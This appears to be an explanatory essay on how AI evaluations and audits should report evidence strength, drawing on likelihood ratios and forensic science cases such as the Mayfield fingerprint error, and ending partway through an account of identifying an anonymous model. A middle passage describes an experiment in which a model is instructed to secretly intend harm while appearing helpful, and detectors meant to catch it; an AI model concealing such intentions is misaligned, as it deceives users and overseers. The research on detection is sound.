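# How AI audits and evaluations should state the strength of evidence that a model has a claimed property

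## What it means to say that a model's behaviour matches a claimed property

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model does. An evaluator gives the model a set of inputs, records the outputs and scores them. An audit uses such tests to check a claim about the model, and the claimed property is what the claimant asserts about it. For example, a company that sells access to a model may claim that customers get the model on the price list. A bank may claim that its screening model treats men and women alike. A developer may claim in a system card (a report of a model's evaluations and the developer's conclusions about risk) that the model cannot help a novice build a weapon. The model's behaviour matches the claimed property when its outputs are what one would expect if the claim were true.

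How strongly a match supports the claim that a model has a property depends on how often models without the property would produce the same outputs, and evaluators cannot learn this from the outputs alone. Forensic scientists faced the same problem in comparing fingerprints, fibres and DNA profiles long before AI evaluators did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### Observation, support and probability

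Suppose a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests. "The model refused 300 of 300 requests" is an observation. "A safe model would be several times more likely to give this result than an unsafe one" describes how strongly the observation supports the claim that the model is safe. "The model is probably safe" gives a probability for the claim itself. Nobody can work out that probability from the 300 refusals alone, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test. A reader who sees only "the model is probably safe" cannot tell how much of the confidence came from the test and how much from what the evaluator already believed.

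*Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, a guide by Jackson, Aitken and Roberts for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses in the United Kingdom, makes the same distinction when it classifies expert testimony. It warns particularly about the phrase "consistent with". A footprint may be consistent with the accused's shoe and equally consistent with 90% of the training shoes that young people wear. The phrase is true, but many listeners will take it to mean a strong association. "The outputs are consistent with model X" can mislead in the same way, because the outputs may be equally consistent with many other models.

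Even a plain report of how a model behaved needs care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from the document that Anthropic, an AI developer, published with its older model Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Without that number, readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive responses.

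Auditors should also state when the evidence leaves a question open. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI pipeline, uses a separate label, "not established", for claims that the available evidence could not settle, and warns against reading it as a finding that a capability is absent.

### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of support is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if a stated alternative is true. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and the alternative if it is below 1. Even a striking observation does not help to choose between them if the ratio is exactly 1.

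Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the probability of the claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

Suppose 95% of models that have a certain property pass a test, and 40% of models that lack it also pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. This should raise a prior probability of 50% that the model has the property to about 70%, and a prior of 10% to about 21%. A failure is more informative, because its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, which should lower a prior of 50% to about 8%. These calculations require the pass rates for both groups. If models without the property also passed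 95% of the time, a pass should leave the probability unchanged.

Likelihood ratios from several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the property, one result does not help us predict the next. Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.375, would have a combined ratio of about 5,700, enough to raise a 50% probability to more than 99.9%. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent. A model that passes the first for some accidental reason will probably pass the rest for the same reason, and in the extreme case the ten passes together have a likelihood ratio of 2.375, the same as a single pass.

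Most sets of prompts lie somewhere in between. The standard correction, an approximation that Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 290 independent ones. When a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts.

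The individual ratios can also be wrong. An evaluator who cannot count how often known models give a certain answer can have another model estimate the probabilities. Amram (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram told a model that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpfully, and collected its ordinary-looking answers. A base model (a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant) then estimated how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. Each answer's score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying ratios. When summed over 30 answers, the scores were higher for the instructed model than for an uninstructed one in 94% of comparisons.

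The scores sorted the answers well, but they were not accurate likelihood ratios. When Amram checked them against answers of known origin, the logarithm of the correct ratio was typically about 0.3 times the logarithm of the nominal one, and between 0.11 and 0.75 times depending on the comparison. At 0.3, a nominal ratio of 5,700 shrinks to about 13. Amram found that an auditor could remove most of the error by giving the audited model each of the rival instructions, scoring its answers and using them to fit a correction, but describes the test of this method as a best case.

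### Class-level and individualising evidence

Repeating a test cannot distinguish between models that all respond to it in the same way, as a second invented example shows. An auditor wants to know which of 100 models is behind an anonymous service and has no initial reason to favour any of them. Five are siblings, versions that one developer built from a common base. All five complete one sentence in the same odd way, and the other 95 never do. The anonymous model also completes it that way.

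The match rules out the other 95 candidates and raises the probability of each of the five siblings from 1% to 20%. Sibling A would certainly produce the match, and so would 4 of the 99 other candidates, so the likelihood ratio is 99/4, or about 25. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior odds of 1 to 99 to give posterior odds of 1 to 4, which is 20%. Running the same test a thousand more times would leave the probability at 20%, because every sibling would pass every time.

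A match of this kind is class-level evidence. Many candidates would produce it, so it narrows the field but doesn't identify one candidate. Individualising evidence is a match so rare among the alternatives that it points to one candidate. Suppose the auditor finds a second quirk that A always shows and that the other four siblings each show 1% of the time. If the anonymous model shows it, the odds on A go from 1 to 4 up to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The two kinds of evidence differ in degree, and a match alone never gives certainty. Jackson and colleagues point out that an expert who declares that this shoe and no other made the mark is in effect claiming that any other shoe had zero probability of producing such a match, which is very hard to justify.

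The example also shows that readers need to know what a likelihood ratio compares in order to interpret it. For sibling A, the ratio is about 25 against the other 99 candidates taken together, but exactly 1 against sibling B. The relevant alternatives are the other models or explanations against which an evaluator weighs a match. The easiest way to overstate a result is to leave out alternatives that would also produce the match. If the auditor had compared A only with models from other developers, the match would have looked conclusive.

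The ratio also depends on the question being asked. Jackson and colleagues describe a robbery in which an intruder tied a woman's wrists with her own tights. If the question is whose DNA is on the tights, a match might have a ratio of millions or billions. But the court wants to know who tied her wrists, and she had worn the tights in a busy pub the evening before, where a stranger's DNA could have got onto them innocently. The ratio for that question may be far smaller, although the laboratory result is the same.

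Evidence about a group is weaker still when applied to a single member. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses the scores of a university class suspected of using AI without permission. The paper deliberately omits a probability for each student because its fitting method forced the 59 individual probabilities to average 0.965, the weight it had found for the group. Most therefore had to be high whatever any one student had done, and listing them would only have repeated the group's result. Similarly, a finding about a family of models can inform the prior odds that one version has the property, but evaluators still have to test that version.

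### The prosecutor's fallacy

The probability that a claim is true depends on how likely it was before the test, as well as on how unlikely a coincidental match is. Suppose an anonymous model answers as model X does, and only 1% of other models answer this way. If there were 1,000 equally likely candidates to begin with, about ten others would also answer this way, so the probability that the model is X is about 1 in 11. People who hear that a coincidental match is unlikely tend to conclude that the claim is unlikely to be false, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. In this example, it would lead an auditor to be 99% sure that the model is X.

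*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives the example of a thief with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million people, 200 of whom fit the description. A match is about 10,000 times as likely for the thief as for a randomly chosen resident (this is the likelihood ratio). Without other evidence, the chance that any one matching resident is the thief is still 1 in 200.

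Reporting the likelihood ratio does not prevent the mistake, because a reader can take the ratio for the posterior odds, which, as Cuellar puts it, amounts to assuming that the prior odds were 1. Her main case, adapted from a real one, concerns a zip pull found in a murder suspect's garden that resembled those on the victim's jacket. By her figures, the match has a likelihood ratio of 101, but the posterior odds that the pull came from the jacket are about 1 in 5 million, because there were some 5 million similar pulls in the state. The prior is low because it treats every zip pull in the state as equally likely to be the one in that garden, although the police presumably had some reason to search there.

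Her more useful result comes from varying an unknown number, the count of zip pulls in the state that do not match. As she varies it, the likelihood ratio ranges from 1 to about 200,000, but the posterior odds do not change, because each extra non-matching pull raises the ratio and lowers the prior odds by the same factor. Anyone can therefore get a large likelihood ratio by adding candidates that nobody seriously suspected to the pool of alternatives.

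Jackson and colleagues recommend that experts usually report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. A handwriting expert who knows of other evidence against a suspect may let it influence the opinion that the suspect "probably wrote" a note, and the court then counts that evidence twice. An evaluator who trusts a developer can make the same mistake by letting that trust influence their conclusion about the model.

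The statisticians Lund and Iyer, cited by Cuellar, dispute this division of labour. They argue that Bayesian reasoning gives no one a reason to adopt someone else's likelihood ratio, and that an expert should help recipients form their own. Another objection is that the expert may not know the relevant frequencies. AI evaluators are better able to estimate these than most forensic examiners, since they can often run the same test on many known models and count how often each result occurs.

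### What a run without failures can show

Many safety claims rest on something not happening. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that a clean record still leaves open at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

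If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials as the numbers that bound the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials.

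Even when a small sample contains no failures, the true failure rate could be well above zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing automated evaluators, records no false alarms on 20 components and reports an upper limit of about 14% on the false-alarm rate. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tests each robot skill in 100 episodes and fails any skill that triggers a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would pass this test 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 2% would pass 13% of the time. For a skill with no aborts in the test, the paper gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the abort rate, rather than the 3% given by the formula above, because it uses a two-sided interval.

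A likelihood ratio, unlike a bound, requires a rival failure rate for comparison. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts favours one rate of harmful answers over another. It favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is very weak evidence. Passive testing of this sort is therefore much less informative about rare failures than about common ones.

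Improving the attack strengthens the evidence more than adding prompts does. If a campaign by skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign favours safety by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1). If the same attackers would break 85% of acceptable models, the factor drops to 1.5 (0.15/0.1). These rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the success rate on unsafe models, a laboratory has to run the attack on a model it knows has the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeded on them.

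The bound covers only the conditions that the evaluator sampled. Three hundred runs without a failure in English chat do not alone show how the same model behaves in another language or when operating software autonomously, because all the failures may occur in those conditions. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because the real queries were ordinary traffic, the comparison does not show how much the test prompts differ from what a determined attacker would send.

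### Whether the test measures the property named

Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly, so a tester picks a task to stand in for it. The degree to which a score on that task is evidence about the property is called its construct validity, a term from psychology, where researchers had the same problem measuring intelligence and personality. Even a large, varied test on which a model never fails may measure something other than the intended property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the task was a good stand-in. In 21.1%, the model had to answer in a set format, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. High scores can also mislead, as when models did markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a well-known set of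 school mathematics problems, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training. One check is to compare tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

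Amram's experiments include a clear failure of this kind. In addition to the secretly harmful model, Amram tested one instructed to love owls and let that love colour its answers. Amram removed every answer that mentioned animals and tried a more general detector, which measured whether the answers fitted an assistant with "a hidden intention" better than an ordinary one. The detector separated the secretly harmful model from an uninstructed model about as well as the specific description had, but it also flagged the owl-loving model. When Amram compared the harmful and owl-loving models directly, with 30 answers from each, the owl-loving model looked more like a model with a hidden intention in about 99% of comparisons. The same reversal appeared in three of the four versions of the test that used base models. The detector was apparently responding to differences from an ordinary assistant's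 answers, whatever their cause. An auditor who had tried it only on the harmful and uninstructed models would have obtained an excellent likelihood ratio and mistaken evidence of unusual answers for evidence of a hidden intention.

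## Forensic science: from claims of unique identification to stated strength of support

For most of the twentieth century, a fingerprint examiner who found a match told the court that one particular finger had left the mark. Examiners of bullets and tool marks made similar claims, often using the phrase "to the exclusion of all others". *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* attributes the long trust in fingerprints to a belief that each person's prints are permanent and unique, the experience of trained examiners, and the courts' acceptance of the technique. Some examiners called the method infallible.

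But unique fingers do not make identification certain. Examiners compare a latent print, the partial and often smudged impression left at a scene, with a clean print taken from a known person, and two different fingers can leave impressions that an examiner cannot tell apart. Experience does little to prevent these errors, because examiners rarely learn which of their casework identifications were wrong. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey in which 183 forensic examiners estimated error rates. Some said that a false positive was impossible, others put the false positive rate for pattern comparisons as high as 50%, and 79% could not name a source for their estimate.

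### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, ten bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, which searched its national database. On 19 March the FBI identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed on the identification, and an independent expert appointed by the court later agreed with them. The Spanish police disagreed, and in May, after the FBI had held Mayfield for two weeks, they matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

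The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) named the unusual similarity between the two men's prints as the primary cause of the misidentification. The prints were not identical, and the examiners had explained away important differences. Mayfield's clear print had also led them to see details in the blurred latent print that were not there. The second and third examiners knew that a colleague had already declared an identification, so the three matching opinions were much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The Inspector General also thought that Mayfield's religion (he was a convert to Islam) had probably made the examiners slower to reconsider.

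The database search had made a close but false match more likely. Suppose that only one finger in 100 million resembles a given latent print closely enough to fool an examiner. A search of 400 million fingers, roughly the number in a database of 40 million people, will on average turn up four such fingers. The resemblance was therefore much weaker evidence against Mayfield than it would have been if the police had first suspected him for another reason and then compared his prints.

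### Measured error rates

In 2009 the US National Research Council reviewed the forensic disciplines. Its report, as quoted in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, found that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to support conclusions about individual sources consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Because this finding was about missing research, it left open the possibility that fingerprint examiners were usually right.

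Seven years later, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) held in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that a method that depends on human judgement needs to be tested in "black-box" studies. In these studies, researchers give examiners pairs of prints whose sources only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST found two such studies of fingerprints.

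In the first study, which the FBI sponsored, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Excluding "inconclusive" answers, they made 6 false identifications in 3,628 decisions on prints from different fingers. That is a rate of 0.17%, with a 95% upper bound of 1 in 306. In the second study, by the Miami-Dade police, 109 examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 such decisions, a rate of 4.2% with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Up to 35 of the 42 may have been clerical errors. Excluding those 35 would lower the upper bound to 1 in 73, but PCAST objected to removing errors from a validation study after the fact.

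PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was a valid method but had a substantial false-positive rate, probably higher than many jurors expected. It wanted examiners to tell courts the measured rates and to stop claiming more certainty than the studies supported. It also preferred that they give the upper bounds, which allow for the limited size of the studies but are easy to mistake for the measured rates. In the Miami-Dade study, examiners were wrong in about 1 in 24 decisions, and the upper bound was 1 in 18.

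*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a follow-up to the FBI study, reports that 72 examiners judged some of the same pairs again after about seven months and repeated 89.1% of their identifications. They repeated none of the four false identifications in the retest. This suggests that a second examiner who does not know the first one's answer, a safeguard Mayfield did not have, would catch many errors.

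An error rate also depends on who took the test and how it was designed. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons, with estimated false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. About 80% of the examiners made no false-positive or false-negative errors, so the average describes hardly any of them well. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a firearms proficiency test with a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. They argue that the design and scoring of such tests limit what can be inferred about casework from any of the figures, good or bad.

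### The ENFSI guideline and its verbal scale

An error rate describes how a method performs across many comparisons, so it does not establish how much weight a court should give to one particular comparison. For example, a clear print with many rare features is better evidence than a faint one. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) addressed this problem in its 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting.

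Under the guideline, an examiner begins with two competing propositions, such as "the seized pistol fired this bullet" and "some other gun fired it". The examiner assesses how probable the observed markings would be if each proposition were true, and reports the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. The examiner leaves the court to judge how probable it is that the pistol fired the bullet.

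The examiner may also put the ratio into words. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give these bands, based on the guideline, with two ways of wording each:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition relative to the second | How much more probable the findings are under the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either | About equally probable |
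| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more |

If the ratio is below 0.5, the examiner inverts it and swaps the propositions. Under the guideline, examiners settle on a number before choosing the words, so that they actually consider both probabilities.

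PCAST's error rates limit how much support an examiner's identification can provide on this scale. If examiners wrongly declare an identification in 1 of 306 decisions on prints from different fingers, a declared identification alone has a likelihood ratio of at most 306, because the probability of declaring one when the prints come from the same finger cannot exceed 100%. A ratio of 306 is "moderately strong" support. At an error rate of 1 in 18, the ratio is at most 18, which is "moderate" support. An examiner who can show that a particular print is unusually clear might justify a higher ratio, but would need data on prints of that quality.

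The bands are arbitrary, and other scales set different boundaries. Morrison and colleagues prefer the wording in the right-hand column because it keeps the form of a likelihood ratio, whereas "strong support" leaves out how probable the findings are under either proposition. They also warn against numbers that rest on judgement alone. In one study, handwriting examiners estimated how common various handwriting features were, and their estimates were off by 20 percentage points on average.

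Some experts instead report a random-match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen alternative would also match. Its reciprocal equals the likelihood ratio only if the true source is certain to match, as with a good DNA sample from one person. If the true source would match only half the time, a random-match probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 500, not 1,000. AI models that sample their answers are usually not certain to match, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

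### Whether an expert can hand over a likelihood ratio

The guideline assumes that a court can use an expert's likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, disputed the usual account of how a court does this. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. If the juror uses the expert's ratio instead, the calculation mixes two people's beliefs, and there is no basis in Bayesian decision theory for doing this.

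The two ratios can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. If the second proposition covers several possible sources, the ratio is

likelihood ratio = P(findings | suspect) / Σ wⱼ P(findings | source j)

where wⱼ is the probability that source j left the trace, supposing that the suspect did not. Take an invented case in which a suspect's DNA certainly matches a trace, an unrelated person would match with a probability of one in a million, and the suspect's brother would match with a probability of 1 in 100. An expert who ignores the brother reports a ratio of a million. A juror who thinks there is a 1% chance that the brother left the trace, if the suspect did not, should arrive at about 9,900. On ENFSI's scale the support drops from "extremely strong" to "strong", and the only disagreement is over a brother about whom the laboratory may know nothing.

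Lund and Iyer therefore wanted any reported likelihood ratio to come with an analysis of its uncertainty. The expert would state criteria for a reasonable statistical model, report the range of ratios produced by models that meet those criteria, and then repeat the analysis with stricter or looser criteria. Readers could then see how much the ratio depended on the data and how much on the assumptions.

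Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called this criticism an attack on a straw man. They agreed that jurors must form their own likelihood ratio and said that nobody had recommended otherwise. In their account, the expert explains the ratio and its basis, the lawyers cross-examine, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the figure. They also denied that there is a "true" ratio from which the expert's could deviate, since a ratio describes someone's state of knowledge. They worried that the criticism would drive experts back to categorical conclusions, which rest on just as many assumptions but disclose fewer of them.

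Lund and Iyer's *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) answered the claim that nobody had recommended borrowing the ratio by quoting several texts that appear to recommend it. One was a 1992 article by Robertson and Vignaux, which suggested that an expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also co-authored the 2018 response.

Lund and Iyer also argued that a juror should treat the expert's opinion as a new piece of evidence and ask how often this expert would give it if the suspect were, or were not, the source. Suppose a laboratory's software reports a likelihood ratio of a million or more in 1 of every 500 tests on people who did not contribute to the sample. A juror who knows only that the software gave such a result should treat it as having a ratio of no more than 500. On this view, the most useful thing an expert can supply is data on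 how the method performs in cases with known answers. Gittelson and colleagues also want validation studies and open assumptions, so the two groups now disagree mostly about whether the expert's own ratio should be the main result reported. Evaluators of AI models can often test models already known to have or lack a property, so they could reasonably report both the ratio and the performance data.

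### How lay readers understand the statements

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which experimenters presented likelihood ratios to lay people, mostly in writing. Many of the experimenters asked participants for their odds before and after receiving the forensic evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, the weight a participant actually gave the evidence.

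Participants generally gave more weight to higher ratios, but they may not have distinguished finely between them. In one experiment, the average response was about the same for ratios of 5 and 55. It was higher for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort evidence into weak and strong, divided somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, most of the bands on the ENFSI scale make no difference to how people weigh the evidence.

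Participants also gave the evidence far less weight than the stated likelihood ratio warranted. When the stated ratio was a million, the median effective ratio, meaning the factor by which participants changed their odds, was often less than ten. The problem was much the same whether the strength of the evidence was given as a numerical likelihood ratio, a random-match probability or a verbal statement. In a study that used all three forms for evidence with a ratio of 100, the median effective ratio was below ten each time. Explaining likelihood ratios in videoed testimony barely helped. Of the participants who heard the explanation, 7 of 232 updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. These counts exclude people who started at even odds, because their answers could equally have come from the prosecutor's fallacy.

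This measure counts participants as correct only if they adopt the expert's ratio, which both sides of the Lund and Iyer dispute say nobody is obliged to do. Someone who suspects that laboratories mix up 1 sample in 100 has good reason to cap any ratio at about 100. But a ratio below ten would imply a false-match rate of more than 10%. Doubts about laboratories also cannot explain why some participants took "weak support" for a proposition as evidence against it, or why 18% of those comparing match probabilities in one study thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million.

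It is unclear whether people understand categorical conclusions such as "identification" any better. Four earlier reviews compared them with ratios and other expressions, but Morrison and colleagues found the experiments too varied to give an answer. One of those reviews concluded that jurors often undervalue forensic evidence and disagree widely about what verbal expressions mean, though they tend to rank those expressions in roughly the right order. None of the 17 papers tested the wording that Morrison and colleagues favour.

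### The dispute over "impossibility"

The international standard ISO 21043-4, published in 2025, covers the interpretation of evidence in every forensic discipline. It requires examiners to assess likelihood ratios, but it also permits a categorical opinion if the examiner judges that "it would be impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true". Examiners must not present such an opinion as a statement of fact.

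In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, a 2026 law journal article, Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that calling any other source "impossible" brings back "to the exclusion of all others" under another name. Like an expert who says that only one shoe could have made a mark, the examiner claims that the evidence has a probability of exactly zero under every alternative. For a bullet, the alternatives include every other gun that could have fired it. An examiner can compare a few of these guns, which the article calls the relevant alternatives, but must dismiss the rest, the "silently obviated" ones, without testing them. The fewer guns an examiner tests, the article points out, the more untested guns the claim of impossibility has to rule out.

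An examiner who tests a random sample of guns and finds none that reproduce the markings cannot rule out that other guns would. If 1,000 randomly chosen guns all fail to reproduce them, the 95% upper bound on the share of guns that would is still about 0.3%, or about 300 guns in a region with 100,000.

Kotsoglou and Biedermann consider a more charitable reading of the clause, in which the condition is so severe that an examiner who applied it honestly would almost never name a source, but they reject this reading as idealistic. The standard's example is an exclusion, the finding that two items do not share a source, where a categorical opinion is easier to defend. But the clause leaves the examiner to judge whether the condition is met, and Morrison and other co-authors had already objected, in a guide to the standard, that such a judgement is vulnerable to bias. The examiners who misidentified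 Mayfield, for example, would presumably have judged that they met the condition.

Kotsoglou and Biedermann allow an exception for closed sets, in which the examiner can check every possible source. An AI auditor is in that position if they know that one of six models produced an output and can test all six. Testing the six best-known models is not enough if another model could have produced the output.

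### Audits of DNA software

Laboratories now use software to calculate likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures, so courts have to rely on audits of the software. A laboratory must test the program before using it in casework, partly to establish which kinds of sample it works for. Some US courts have excluded results from samples outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these audits.

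*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the ASB 018 standard with five audit reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Only one, a 2024 report by the Maryland State Police, claims to follow the standard, and three predate it. The paper finds that all five could count as compliant if the requirements are read as permissively as their wording allows. The failings it describes are departures from the standard's aims, which the paper infers from the standard's text and an accompanying factsheet.

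One aim is to test the program together with the analyst who operates it. The analyst must estimate how many people contributed to a mixture, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the likelihood ratio. The Palm Beach and Maryland audits gave the program the true number. A New York audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the resulting ratios wrongly supported the conclusion that a real contributor was absent. The same report said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain failures, but the laboratory had not tested this.

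Under the standard, laboratories should also decide in advance what performance is acceptable, but the reports seldom stated a criterion. In Maryland's tests the false-positive rate reached 1.3% and the false-negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Other reports called wrong results "not unexpected" or "non-intuitive", and one said that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". A laboratory that has not defined failure beforehand can describe almost any result in this way.

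Sample sizes varied widely and without explanation. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York used 40 to measure how well the program distinguished contributors from non-contributors. Maryland used a single four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers. Several reports described their samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA or in the proportions of the mixture, so an outsider cannot tell which conditions the laboratory had covered.

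The most serious omission is that no laboratory in the five audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample, which was the purpose of the exercise. Some laboratories decided to call ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, inconclusive. This does not prevent a false positive with a very high ratio, which the program can produce when a non-contributor shares much of a real contributor's DNA profile.

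Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard for much of this. It directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, and a laboratory can do both without measuring how often a wrong number leads to a wrong answer. It requires "sufficient" studies without defining "sufficient" or requiring the laboratory to define it. It mentions limitations but does not require reports to list them.

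Five reports are a small sample, since STRmix's makers counted 91 US laboratories using it, and possibly an unusual one, since few of those laboratories have published their audits. Two of the study's authors also often testify as expert witnesses about such software. But the reports are public, so readers can check whether the criteria are missing. Judges may not do so. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated one program's compliance with standards, including those of the academy's board, as a reason to admit its results.

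## Ox Alpha: naming an anonymous model one level at a time

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter said only that the company behind the model had chosen to remain anonymous. AI developers release models this way to collect feedback before an official launch, but users cannot tell who receives their data or what terms apply. Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to name itself and never got a credible answer.

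Three days later, an independent researcher in Beijing collected measurements that pointed to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu). On 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had not yet released. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes the audit as four stages, numbered 0 to 3. Stages 0 to 2 examine how the operator has set up the model, and only Stage 3 relies on the model's answers.

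### Matching the configuration

In Stage 0, the auditor uses the Internet Archive's saved copies of the page to recover the settings that the operator listed at launch. These include the context window (the amount of text, in tokens, that the model can process at once), the maximum output length and the accepted input types. Launch settings matter because operators change them. Polaris Alpha, an anonymous preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had a listed context window of 262,144 tokens, but GPT-5.1 has 400,000. An auditor who compared the two figures without knowing that settings can change could have ruled out the right model. Xi reports a similar change for Ox Alpha, from 1,048,576 tokens to 1,310,720 after its release, although OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026), the page for the free version, still lists the smaller number.

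In Stage 1, the auditor compares these settings with those of every model in the platform's catalogue. OpenRouter listed 422 models on 23 August, and each added requirement left fewer of them:

| Setting that had to match | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Maximum output of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Reasoning always on, with maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Text, image and video input | 1 |

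Narrowing 422 entries to one did not identify Ox Alpha. The last three entries were Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", which appears to be another name for Z.ai's newest model. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *FW GLM 5.3*, GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so the final requirement should have removed it, and the one remaining entry was presumably Ox Alpha's own. The right answer was not in the catalogue. Xi treated the last step as supplementary and took the six entries, not the one, into the next stage.

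Stage 1 found a relative of Ox Alpha because Z.ai had given both models similar settings. Z.ai's *Model Overview* describes the text parameters of GLM-5.3-Flash as consistent with those of GLM-5.3. The match is class-level evidence, since another company's unreleased model with the same settings would have matched equally well, and an auditor counting matches in a catalogue would miss it.

### Comparing token counts

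Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different model families usually have different tokenizers. Services that charge by the token report how many tokens each request contained, so an auditor can send the same text to two models and compare the counts. Before this audit, in February 2026, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (Dean, 2026) compared tokenizers to test whether another anonymous model was Z.ai's GLM-5.

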